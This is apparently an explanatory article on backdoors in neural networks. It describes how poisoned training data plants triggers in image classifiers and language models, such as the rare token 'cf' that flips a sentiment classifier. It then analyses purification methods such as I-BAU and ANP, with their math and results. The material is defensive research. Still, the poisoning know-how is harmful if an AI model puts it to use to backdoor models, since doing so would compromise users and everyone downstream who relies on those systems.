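# Removing backdoors from neural networks by adversarial unlearning and pruning, in image and language models

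## What a backdoor is and what it takes to remove one

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule that makes the network produce an output the attacker chose whenever a certain feature, the trigger, appears in its input. Without the trigger, the network behaves as its user expects. The rule is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An ordinary image classifier has millions of weights, so nobody can find the rule by reading them. The risk arises because many people pay someone else to train their network, or download a trained model and adapt it to their own task.

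Purification means changing a backdoored model so that its backdoor no longer works but its normal performance is preserved. One family of purification methods searches for a worst-case change to the input or to the model's internals, one that makes the model fail, and then alters the model until that change no longer causes the failure.

### How poisoned data plants the rule

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, copied randomly chosen training images, added a trigger to the copies, gave them a target label, and trained a network on the clean and poisoned images together. Suppose the trigger is a white square in one corner and the target label is "aeroplane". The poisoned images show dogs, ships and lorries, all labelled "aeroplane", and only the square predicts that label. Training lowers the error on both kinds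 of image, so the network learns to recognise dogs and ships in clean images and to output "aeroplane" when the square is present, whatever else the image shows.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the attacker's objective as a sum of two parts:

$$\theta_P=\arg\min_\theta\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{(x^*,y_t)\in D_p}L(f_\theta(x^*),y_t)\Big]$$

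Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $L$ is the loss (a measure of how wrong an output is), $D_c$ is the clean data, and $D_p$ is the poisoned data. Each input $x^*$ in $D_p$ contains the trigger and has the target label $y_t$. The first sum keeps the model useful, and the second installs the backdoor.

The poison ratio is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned. In *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) mostly used a high ratio, 20%. They poisoned 10,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With the white square as the trigger, the resulting network sent 98.28% of triggered test images to the target class. Much less poison can be enough, since a watermark trigger with a ratio of 0.5%, or about 250 images, still sent 98.58% of them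 there.

Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor. Gu and colleagues trained backdoored networks to recognise handwritten digits, using one or a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger. On clean images, the networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor. They also trained a road-sign detector with a yellow square as one of its triggers. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

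The same attack works on text, with a rare word in place of the white square. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, attacked a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave one sentence, which called a film lifeless, a 0.10% chance of being positive. Inserting the meaningless token "cf" raised the chance to 100%. This attack is harder than the one with the white square, because the attacker poisons a general language model that the victim then fine-tunes, or trains further, on clean data. The backdoor survives because the victim's data hardly ever contains "cf", so fine-tuning barely changes the token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the model. A common word such as "the" would be a poor trigger, because it would activate the backdoor in innocent sentences and fine-tuning would probably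 overwrite its embedding.

### What counts as a successful repair

Two metrics describe a backdoored or repaired classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs it classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs for which it gives the output the attacker chose. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants high clean accuracy and a low ASR.

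How low the ASR should be after a repair depends on which test images are counted. If a test set has ten equally common classes and the tester puts the white square on every image, a tenth of those images still show aeroplanes. A repaired model that ignores the square and correctly classifies them has an ASR of 10%, though no backdoor is left. Random guessing would give the same figure, and Zeng and colleagues treat an ASR near this chance level as a success, which is about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on GTSRB, a collection of German road signs in 43 classes. An ASR far below chance would mean that the model had begun to misclassify real aeroplanes when the square is present. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, first remove the test images that already belong to the target class, so their ideal ASR is close to zero. Kurita and colleagues do the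 same with sentences and call the measure the label flip rate, but even a clean model scores 4.2% on it through ordinary mistakes. An ASR of 9% in one paper and 1% in another may therefore describe equally good repairs.

A low ASR also means little without the clean accuracy next to it. Zeng and colleagues tested training with differential privacy as a defence, which adds noise to limit how much any single example can affect the model. Against one trigger, it brought the ASR down to 13.72%, but clean accuracy was only 11.68%. The ASR was low because the model had hardly learned anything.

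### What the defender has to work with

Papers on backdoor removal assume much the same setting. The defender has the weights of a suspect model and a clean set, which is a small collection of correctly labelled examples without triggers. The defender doesn't have the original training data or know the trigger or the target. The clean set is too small to train a good model from scratch. Zeng and colleagues give the defender 5,000 images in their main tests and as few as 100 in their hardest one, while Wu and Wang allow 500 in their main comparison.

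The defender can therefore measure clean accuracy but not ASR. Researchers can report both because they planted the backdoor themselves. Someone repairing a downloaded model has no triggered inputs to test it on, so they have to decide when to stop without knowing how far the ASR has fallen.

He also has to reckon with triggers of very different kinds:

- A fixed patch is the same small pattern in the same place on every image, like the white square.
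- A blended image is a second picture laid faintly over the whole input. A Hello Kitty cartoon is a common test case.
- A warped image has nothing added to it. The attacker bends the picture slightly and smoothly, as in the attack called WaNet.
- An input-dependent trigger is a different pattern for each image, which the attacker computes from that image. The standard example is the input-aware backdoor, or IAB.
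- Clean-label poisoning is a way of planting a trigger. The attacker puts it only on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so that someone checking labels finds no error. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, did this with a sinusoidal stripe pattern.
- A word trigger is a token or short phrase inserted into a text, such as "cf".
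- A syntax trigger is a sentence structure. The attacker rewrites the text to fit a chosen grammatical template.
- A style trigger is a manner of writing, such as biblical English, into which the attacker recasts the text.

The number of targets varies too. In an all-to-all attack, a single trigger shifts every class to the next one, so no class stands out as the target. For example, the model labels a triggered 3 as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5.

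### Adversarial training and universal perturbations

The worst-case search comes from a neighbouring field. Even an honest network makes mistakes on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly with the purpose of misleading it. The standard remedy, adversarial training, is a minimax problem: an inner step looks for the worst case, and an outer step changes the model to withstand it. For $n$ examples $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

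$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le C} L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)$$

The inner step keeps the model fixed and, for each input, searches for the perturbation $\delta_i$, no larger than a bound $C$, that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. The two steps alternate until the loss settles.

In this formula every input has a perturbation of its own. A fixed trigger is different, because one and the same pattern has to work on every image. Zeng and colleagues therefore move the maximum outside the sum:

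$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)$$

The single $\delta$ here is a universal perturbation, one change that makes a model err on most inputs when added to all of them. For the same bound, a universal adversary can never do more damage than one who tailors the change to each input, since the tailored changes could all be the same. A model that withstands the per-input changes of the first problem therefore also withstands the universal changes of the second, but it has had to guard against much that a fixed trigger never does. Solving the second problem gives roughly what a defender with a small clean set needs, provided the trigger can be added to an input. A warp or a sentence structure can't be added in any obvious way.

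It was not clear beforehand that this would help against backdoors. Universal perturbations also exist in clean networks, and Gu and colleagues distinguished these, which they regarded as bugs, from weaknesses that someone has planted. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) went further. They did not expect defences against adversarial examples to work on backdoors, because a backdoored network has in a sense learned its training data correctly. That is true, but the minimax problem does not depend on where a weakness came from. If one pattern raises the loss on nearly every clean image, the objective of the inner step favours moving towards it. The formula does not guarantee, however, that the step will arrive at the attacker's pattern rather than some natural weakness of the network.

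### The older repairs

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on the clean set and hope that it forgets the trigger. Liu and colleagues explain why it often doesn't. In many backdoored networks, the neurons (the small units that make up each layer) that respond to the trigger are dormant on clean inputs, meaning that they output zero. A dormant neuron contributes nothing to the loss, so training on clean data doesn't push its weights to change. In one speech-recognition backdoor, fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 77% to 43.5%.

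Fine-pruning, the method Liu and colleagues propose, targets the dormant neurons. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, removes neurons from a late layer, starting with the least active, until accuracy begins to fall, and then fine-tunes the remaining network. This cut the speech backdoor's success rate to 2%. But Liu and colleagues also built an attack that trains the clean and backdoor behaviour into the same neurons and leaves the dormant ones as decoys. Against this attack, pruning alone could match its earlier success on the speech network only by losing 55 points of clean accuracy. Fine-tuning after pruning did remove the backdoor, because its neurons were now active on clean inputs and training could change them.

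Later tests of fine-pruning disagree widely. Against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 99.73% in *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), 96.66% in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, and 5.34% in Wu and Wang's. The three groups used different networks and different amounts of clean data. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-pruning failed in their test because the network's last convolutional layer has too few neurons, so backdoor and ordinary functions mix there. If they are right, fine-pruning's success depends on the width of the network, which the defender did not choose.

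*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tries to recover the trigger. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign clean images to that class. A class that needs an unusually small pattern is suspect, and the defender can then retrain the model on images that carry the recovered pattern and their correct labels. The method assumes that most classes are not targets. Against an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, in which every class is a target, Zeng and colleagues found that it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 85.02% to 82.88%. It also left a blended trigger with an ASR of 33.96%. Because the method treats each class separately, its running time grows with the number of classes, from about six minutes for ten classes to half an hour for 43.

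Attention distillation, the method of Li and colleagues, removes a backdoor without looking for its trigger. The defender fine-tunes one copy of the backdoored model and uses it as a teacher for the original. The original is trained to predict the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image a layer responds most strongly, at several depths. Each map sums over many neurons, so matching it also affects, to some extent, neurons that clean inputs don't activate. With 5% of the training data as a clean set, the average ASR over six attacks fell from 99.04% to 7.22%, compared with 37.36% for plain fine-tuning. With 1%, attention distillation left it at 35.93%. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), who propose a rival method in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, criticize the remaining ASR and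 the loss of accuracy. In one case on the road signs, Zeng and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall from 97.69% to 15.19%. They blame the method's standard image preparation, which includes random mirroring that can change a sign's meaning.

Two methods respond to these failures, and both solve a minimax problem. I-BAU, by Zeng and colleagues, searches for the worst universal perturbation and adjusts the whole model to withstand it, assuming only that the trigger's size is limited. Wu and Wang think that reconstructing triggers has become infeasible because attackers now use natural, invisible and changing ones. Their method, ANP, perturbs neurons instead of the input. It gives each neuron a mask, a multiplier between 0 and 1, and uses the masks to switch off the neurons that most easily make the model fail when perturbed. I-BAU depends on its search finding the weakness the attacker planted.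 ANP needs the backdoor to use only neurons the model can do without, but Liu and colleagues had already built a backdoor that used neurons the model needs.

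## Searching for a universal trigger and training against it: I-BAU

I-BAU, short for Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, is a method for solving the minimax problem with a universal perturbation. Zeng and colleagues write $H$ for the average loss on the perturbed images,

$$H(\delta,\theta)=\frac{L(f_\theta(x_1+\delta),y_1)+\dots+L(f_\theta(x_n+\delta),y_n)}{n},$$

and look for the weights that solve $\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}H(\delta,\theta)$.

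An attacker who wants the answer "aeroplane" would look for a pattern that lowers the loss for that label. The defender doesn't know the target, so I-BAU looks for a pattern that raises the loss for the correct label. A pattern that works like the white square raises this loss a lot, because it makes the model wrong on every image that doesn't show an aeroplane. The trigger of an all-to-all attack, which *Neural Cleanse* could not handle, does too. But this search is less specific, so it may find an ordinary weakness of the network instead of the backdoor.

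Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, argue that a perturbation must closely match the backdoor's features and leave the main content of the image intact, or training against it will erode what the model knows about clean images and fail to remove the backdoor fully. Their objective for the defender also includes a separate term for the loss on clean images, which I-BAU's objective lacks. Since $\delta=0$ is one of the permitted perturbations, the worst-case loss can never be lower than the clean loss, so reducing the worst-case loss also limits the clean loss, but only if the search finds the worst case.

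### Why plain alternation was erratic

The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate the two steps, as adversarial training does. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times on CIFAR-10 against the white square, using an existing algorithm for universal perturbations. The ASR varied widely between runs. Within a run it tended to fall, but slowly and in jumps. A defender who can't measure the ASR couldn't tell whether a run had gone well.

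They partly blame the perturbation algorithm, which computes a change for each image separately and adds the changes together. If brightening a pixel fools the model on one image and darkening the same pixel fools it on another, the two changes cancel, and the sum may not fool the model on either image.

Their other explanation concerns the outer step. Let $g(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}H(\delta,\theta)$ be the worst-case loss. To lower it, the outer step needs the gradient of $g$, and a change in $\theta$ affects $g$ in two ways: it alters the loss for the current $\delta$, and it alters which $\delta$ is worst. Danskin's theorem allows adversarial training to ignore the shift in $\delta$. If $\delta^*$ is the single worst perturbation, then

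$$\nabla g(\theta)=\nabla_\theta H(\delta^*,\theta).$$

The reason is easiest to see when $\delta^*$ lies inside the bound. The loss as a function of $\delta$ is flat at this maximum, so a small shift in $\delta^*$ hardly changes the loss.

Zeng and colleagues object that the theorem requires the exact maximum, which gradient steps on a neural network don't find, and that it holds only for convex losses. The claim about convexity is too strong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) applies the theorem to losses that are continuously differentiable in the weights, without requiring convexity. The claim may come from a convex version of the theorem, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states.

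The objection about the exact maximum is sound. Many networks use functions with corners, where ordinary gradients don't exist, so they need a more general form of the theorem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that this form also requires at least one optimal inner solution, and that a suboptimal one can produce a gradient of zero, which stops training.

It is less clear how much this explains the erratic runs. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) makes the same point about the theorem, but adds that ordinary adversarial training still works well in practice. If inexact maxima do little harm there, the instability may come more from poor universal perturbations than from the part of the gradient that plain alternation omits.

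### The implicit hypergradient

I-BAU puts that part of the gradient back. Write $\delta(\theta)$ for whatever perturbation the search returns, to make explicit that it depends on the weights, and let $\psi(\theta)=H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla\psi(\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta H}_{\text{direct term}}+\underbrace{(\nabla\delta(\theta))^\top\,\nabla_\delta H}_{\text{indirect term}}.$$

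The direct term is the gradient that adversarial training already uses. The indirect term multiplies the remaining gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ by the response Jacobian, $\nabla\delta(\theta)$. This matrix shows how much each entry of the perturbation would change if each weight changed slightly.

Nobody can read the response Jacobian off the network, but the implicit function theorem gives a formula for it. Suppose the search has reached a stationary point, where the slope in $\delta$ is zero. As $\theta$ changes slightly, $\delta(\theta)$ moves so as to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating the equation $\nabla_\delta H(\delta(\theta),\theta)=0$ with respect to $\theta$ therefore gives

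$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\;\nabla\delta(\theta)+\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H=0,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\nabla\delta(\theta)=-\left(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H.$$

Here $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in $\delta$, which must be invertible. Putting the result into the chain rule gives the implicit hypergradient:

$$\nabla\tilde\psi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta H-\left(\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H\right)^\top\left(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\right)^{-1}\nabla_\delta H.$$

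This derivation is odd because the formula for the Jacobian is exact only at a stationary point, where $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero. The indirect term therefore vanishes, and Danskin's direct term would have been enough. Zeng and colleagues use the formula as an approximation where the search has stopped short of a stationary point. They justify this by analogy with optimisation methods that use second derivatives, which are known to tolerate inaccurate ones.

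A one-dimensional example shows why the approximation can work. Take $H=\theta\delta-\delta^2/2$ at $\theta=2$. The slope in $\delta$ is $\theta-\delta$, so the maximum is at $\delta=2$. The worst-case loss is $g(\theta)=\theta^2/2$, and its true gradient is $\theta=2$. Suppose the search stops at $\delta=1$. The direct term is $\partial H/\partial\theta=\delta=1$, half the true gradient. The remaining slope in $\delta$ is $2-1=1$. The second derivative in $\delta$ is $-1$ and the mixed derivative is 1, so the response is $-(1)/(-1)=1$ and the indirect term is $1\times1=1$. The two terms sum to 2, which matches the true gradient. If the search had stayed at $\delta=0$, the direct term would have been zero and could not have changed the weights by itself, but the indirect term would have been 2.

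The correction is exact here because $H$ is quadratic. For other functions, it removes most of the error when the search has nearly finished and less when the search has stopped early. For example, with $H=\theta\delta-\delta^3/3$ at $\theta=4$, the nearby maximum is at $\delta=2$ and the true gradient is 2. At $\delta=1.8$, the direct term is off by 0.2 and the corrected gradient by 0.011. At $\delta=1$, the direct term is off by 1 and the corrected gradient by 0.5. *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) reports the same pattern for a related technique, which differentiates through the steps of the search. That technique's error is close to the square of the direct formula's error.

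However, the bound on $\delta$ can make the correction wrong. If $\delta$ can't exceed 1 in the quadratic example, the worst permitted perturbation is exactly 1 and stays there when $\theta$ changes slightly, so the true gradient is 1. The direct term already equals 1, and the indirect term wrongly adds another 1. The derivation fails because it requires the slope to be zero at the worst perturbation, and the slope isn't zero at the edge of the permitted region. A larger bound makes this error less likely.

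### One round of the algorithm

I-BAU repeats four steps for a chosen number of rounds:

1. Set $\delta$ to zero.
2. Take several gradient steps that raise $H$ by changing $\delta$. Whenever $\delta$ grows larger than $C$, scale it back to that size.
3. Compute the implicit hypergradient at the resulting $\delta$.
4. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

The gradient steps act on one $\delta$ for the whole clean set, so no separate changes have to be added up afterwards.

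I-BAU computes the hypergradient without building or inverting the Hessian. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the Hessian has about 9.4 million entries, and inverting it in every round would be slow. The algorithm needs only the vector $v$ that satisfies $(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H)\,v=\nabla_\delta H$. An iterative solver starts from a guess for $v$ and improves it using only products of the Hessian with a vector, which ordinary deep-learning software can compute directly.

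Zeng and colleagues used five iterations of a fixed-point solver. In the quadratic example, the right answer is $v=-1$. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.5, the solver produces $-0.5$, then $-0.75$, and reaches about $-0.97$ after five iterations, so the gradient is 1.97 instead of 2. The solver relies on $H$ curving downwards in $\delta$. If the second derivative were $+1$, each iteration would move further from the answer.

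The solver also saves memory because it needs only the final $\delta$, while methods that differentiate through the whole search have to store every step. Implementers should take the sign of the indirect term from the derivation, which has a minus, because the algorithm box in the October 2021 version of the paper has a plus. In the quadratic example, a plus would give a gradient of 0.

The settings vary a good deal. The paper gives 0.1 as its general learning rate, but uses 0.0001 on a different network against a warped trigger. In *I-BAU*, the code that accompanies the paper, Zeng, Chen and colleagues give an example with a rate of 0.001, three rounds and five solver iterations. BackdoorBench's *defense.i_bau*, a separate implementation in a public library of attacks and defences, has a default limit of ten rounds and ten iterations.

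### The theorems and their assumptions

Zeng and colleagues prove one theorem about convergence and two about generalisation. The convergence theorem bounds the distance between the computed hypergradient and the gradient that a fully converged search would give, and this bound shrinks to zero as the number of search steps grows.

The proof assumes that $H$ is strongly convex in $\delta$, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. This is the wrong assumption for a maximisation, because a function that curves upwards everywhere has no peak inside the bound. Gradient ascent on $\delta^2/2$, for instance, moves away from zero at every step until it hits the edge. In the proof, the derivative of the ascent step has the sign of a descent step, so the argument in effect covers an inner minimisation. Assuming downward curvature instead would repair it.

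The repaired assumption holds for the quadratic example but not in general for deep networks, whose loss can have many peaks and valleys as $\delta$ changes. The theorem is also only about the accuracy of a gradient, so it doesn't establish any connection between the peak that the search reaches and the attacker's trigger.

The generalisation theorems address a different worry. The outer step teaches the model to withstand $\delta$ on the clean set, and the defender wants it to withstand $\delta$ on new images too. For a linear classifier, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

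$$\Pr[\text{error on }x+\delta]\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma(\theta)+\frac{2C_\theta(\chi+C)}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}}.$$

$\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of perturbed clean-set images that the model gets wrong, or gets right by a margin of less than $\gamma$. $C_\theta$ and $\chi$ limit the size of the weights and inputs, respectively. The rest of the bound shrinks as the number of clean images $n$ grows.

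The equivalent bound for an adversary who tailors a perturbation to each image has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in the middle term, where $d$ is the number of values in an input. For CIFAR-10 that factor is about 55. This supports the universal formulation, because with few images a defender can learn to resist one shared change more reliably than a separate change for every input. But the guarantee is weak at practical sample sizes. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.37 with 100 images and 0.05 with 5,000.

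For neural networks, Zeng and colleagues again conclude that more clean images improve generalisation, but their printed bound doesn't support this. It has $n$ in the denominator and two factors in the numerator that each grow like $\sqrt n$. One of these factors is easy to miss because it is inside the definition of $a_1$, a constant that limits the size of the first layer's weights together with the perturbation. The two factors cancel the $n$ and leave logarithms that grow with $n$, so the bound, read literally, gets slightly worse with more data.

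In the I-BAU experiments, however, more clean data did help, at least against the watermark trigger. The repaired network's error on triggered images from the clean set differed from its error on new triggered images by 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000. The theorem doesn't explain why the gap shrank.

The test of network width has a similar problem. The bound grows with the width of the widest layer, but the measured gap fell from 0.35 points in a network of width 512 to 0.24 points in one of width 1,024. Zeng and colleagues say this result agrees with the theorem, although the gap moved in the opposite direction from the bound. The networks also had different architectures, so something other than width may have caused the drop.

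### Single triggers on photographs and road signs

For the main experiments, Zeng and colleagues trained a small VGG image classifier with six convolutional layers. They used a poison ratio of 20% on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and set $C$ to 10. They took the defender's 5,000 clean images from each test set and evaluated the repaired models on the rest.

The seven triggers included the white square and the faint Hello Kitty picture. Two others were barely visible patterns, one limited in how many values it changes (labelled $\ell_0$) and the other in its overall size ($\ell_2$). The smooth trigger avoids the traces that many triggers leave in an image's frequency spectrum. An optimisation procedure tuned the two Trojan triggers, a square and a watermark. The table gives the results for I-BAU in percentages.

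| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy, before → after | CIFAR-10 ASR, before → after | GTSRB accuracy, before → after | GTSRB ASR, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White square | 84.94 → 83.35 | 98.28 → 12.30 | 97.69 → 99.38 | 99.18 → 3.32 |
| Hello Kitty blend | 84.82 → 82.30 | 99.78 → 12.96 | 97.44 → 98.89 | 99.91 → 5.01 |
| Invisible, $\ell_0$ | 85.36 → 84.08 | 100 → 9.54 | 97.72 → 99.24 | 100 → 0.42 |
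| Invisible, $\ell_2$ | 85.26 → 83.48 | 100 → 7.48 | 97.57 → 97.75 | 99.91 → 0.45 |
| Smooth | 85.34 → 83.46 | 99.24 → 18.30 | 97.87 → 98.96 | 99.89 → 0.22 |
| Trojan square | 84.76 → 83.18 | 99.66 → 9.82 | 98.12 → 99.04 | 99.98 → 5.11 |
| Trojan watermark | 84.92 → 83.58 | 99.96 → 3.42 | 97.84 → 99.44 | 100 → 2.55 |
| All-to-all, white square | 86.38 → 80.34 | 85.02 → 10.46 | 97.10 → 99.13 | 95.42 → 0.04 |

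I-BAU's advantage is its consistency. Zeng and colleagues count a repair as a failure if the ASR stays above 20% or clean accuracy drops by more than ten points. Each of the six other defences failed in at least three of the CIFAR-10 cases, while I-BAU did not fail in any. Other defences often did better in individual cases. TABOR, another method that recovers triggers, reduced the ASR of the white square to 8.12% with slightly higher accuracy. Fine-pruning, which did badly against nearly every other attack, reduced the ASR of the smooth trigger to 9.44%.

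I-BAU's weakest single-trigger result is on the smooth trigger, where its ASR of 18.30% passes only because the threshold is 20%. If a tenth of the test images belonged to the target class, that ASR would mean the model still classified at least 9% of the other images as that class.

I-BAU probably also left part of the all-to-all backdoor on CIFAR-10 in place, with an ASR of 10.46%. The attacker wants each class to be labeled as the next one, which a well-repaired model should do only by ordinary error. The repaired model was wrong on about 20% of clean images. If it were wrong as often on triggered images, and its errors fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, the ASR would be about 2%. That is a better baseline than the 10% expected from random guessing. Attention distillation reached 2.34%, though it lowered accuracy to 75.70%. On the road signs, I-BAU left an ASR of 0.04%, which shows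 no sign of a remaining backdoor.

The CIFAR-10 figures depend on when Zeng and colleagues stopped training. Training against $\delta$ gradually lowers accuracy on this dataset, so they report I-BAU at the point where its accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective rival. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a defender could not use it to decide when to stop, because identifying the most effective rival requires knowing the ASR. On GTSRB they ran 100 rounds in every case, and accuracy rose in most cases, because the 5,000 clean images served as extra training data. The GTSRB results are therefore better evidence of what a defender could achieve without knowing the ASR.

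### Seven triggers at once

In a harder test, Zeng and colleagues put all seven triggers into one model, each with its own target class. They combined seven poisoned copies of the CIFAR-10 training set into a single set of 350,000 images. With seven of the ten classes as targets, *Neural Cleanse* detected none of the triggers.

I-BAU lowered the average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. The ASR was still 18.64% for the white square and 18.24% for the Hello Kitty blend. Attention distillation reached a slightly lower average ASR, 10.93%, at nearly the same accuracy. On GTSRB, I-BAU lowered the average ASR from 99.37% to 4.18%, and accuracy rose from 97.18% to 99.09%. The best of the other defenses on GTSRB, DeepInspect, which trains a second network to generate triggers, left an ASR of 7.21%.

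I-BAU needed more than 200 rounds to suppress all seven triggers on CIFAR-10. The two Trojan patterns were among the easiest to find, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that triggers an attacker has optimised may be easier for another optimisation to find.

### Stability, bounds and small clean sets

Against the white-square trigger on CIFAR-10, I-BAU worked far better than plain alternation. It usually needed only one round, the ASR fell more smoothly within each run, and clean accuracy ended slightly higher. But I-BAU both uses the hypergradient and replaces the old perturbation algorithm with gradient steps on one shared $\delta$. Testing the new search with only the direct term would have separated the two effects. Without that test, the results are good evidence that I-BAU is more stable than plain alternation, but not that the implicit hypergradient is the reason.

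The number of rounds also depended on the graphics card, which shouldn't matter. The same experiments took more rounds on two other types of card, and Zeng and colleagues recommend using the same type they used to reproduce the exact results. This is a practical problem for a defender who must fix the number of rounds in advance.

The bound $C$ is easier to choose. I-BAU was tested on GTSRB against a watermark trigger of size 8.74, with bounds of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, and with no limit beyond the normal range of pixel values. With bounds larger than the trigger, it repaired the model effectively and reduced accuracy only slightly. A large bound is therefore recommended. It also keeps $\delta$ away from the edge of the allowed region, where the hypergradient's correction is incorrect.

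Poisoning less of the training set made little difference to I-BAU's results. With 5% of the set poisoned, I-BAU reduced the watermark's ASR from 99.88% to 9.78%. With 0.5% poisoned, the ASR after I-BAU was 13.08%. *Neural Cleanse* did about as well at 0.5%, with an ASR of 12.9% and slightly higher accuracy.

The size of the clean set mattered more, and mainly for accuracy. Zeng and colleagues repaired the same watermark model, which began with an accuracy of 84.92% and an ASR of 99.96%, with fewer and fewer images:

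| Clean images | Accuracy after I-BAU | ASR after I-BAU |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,500 | 82.21% | 6.96% |
| 500 | 80.07% | 5.20% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 4.00% |

With 100 images, Neural Cleanse, TABOR and fine-pruning all left the ASR above 97%. DeepInspect lowered it to 1.12% but reduced accuracy to 69.51%, and attention distillation reduced accuracy to 36.14%. I-BAU had the best balance of low ASR and high accuracy, though it reduced accuracy by eight points.

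In the main CIFAR-10 tests, I-BAU removed the watermark more thoroughly than any other trigger, so this result is only weak evidence about whether 100 images would be enough against the smooth trigger or the white square. The 4% ASR is also well below chance, which may mean that the model misclassifies real members of the target class when they carry the watermark.

### The claimed speed-up

Zeng and colleagues state that in the single-target setting I-BAU is more than 13 times faster than the most efficient rival, and their code page repeats the figure. Their timing table doesn't bear it out. It lists the average time each defence took to bring the ASR below 20%:

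| Defence | CIFAR-10, seconds | GTSRB, seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| I-BAU | 6.82 | 7.84 |
| Fine-pruning | 45.33 | 83.78 |
| Attention distillation | 79.90 | 79.14 |
| *Neural Cleanse* | 384.92 | 1,864.96 |
| DeepInspect | 394.38 | 472.21 |
| TABOR | 1,123.31 | 3,529.70 |

I-BAU is 6.6 times faster than fine-pruning, its fastest rival on CIFAR-10, and 10.1 times faster than attention distillation, its fastest rival on GTSRB. Fine-pruning rarely worked, however, and its GTSRB entry is puzzling because in the main results it never brought the ASR below 20% on that dataset. Excluding it would make attention distillation the fastest rival on CIFAR-10 as well, with a ratio of 11.7, still below 13.

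I-BAU is fast mainly because one round is usually enough against a single target, and because its running time, unlike that of *Neural Cleanse*, doesn't grow in proportion to the number of classes. The timings don't cover the seven-trigger attack, where I-BAU needed over 200 rounds.

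## Finding and masking sensitive neurons: AWP and ANP

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) searches for the worst-case perturbation of the network rather than of the input image. Its inner step comes from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* to help networks resist adversarial examples rather than to remove backdoors. The similarly named Adversarial Weight Masking (AWM), from *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022), is a later method that does target backdoors.

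### Worst-case changes to the weights

Adversarial training works far better on training images than on new ones. In one CIFAR-10 run, the network withstood attacks on 84% of its training images but on only 43% of test images. Wu, Xia and Wang noticed that this gap was smaller in networks whose loss stayed low when their weights moved a little. They therefore added a second maximum, over the weights, to the minimax problem:

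$$\min_w\ \max_{v}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le C} L(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|\ \text{in every layer } l.$$

$w$ stands for the weights, $x_i'$ is an altered version of image $x_i$, and $v$ is a change to the weights that all images share. In each layer, $v$ can be at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the size of the weights. The limit has to be relative because, in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. An absolute limit would be stricter for one version of the network than for the other.

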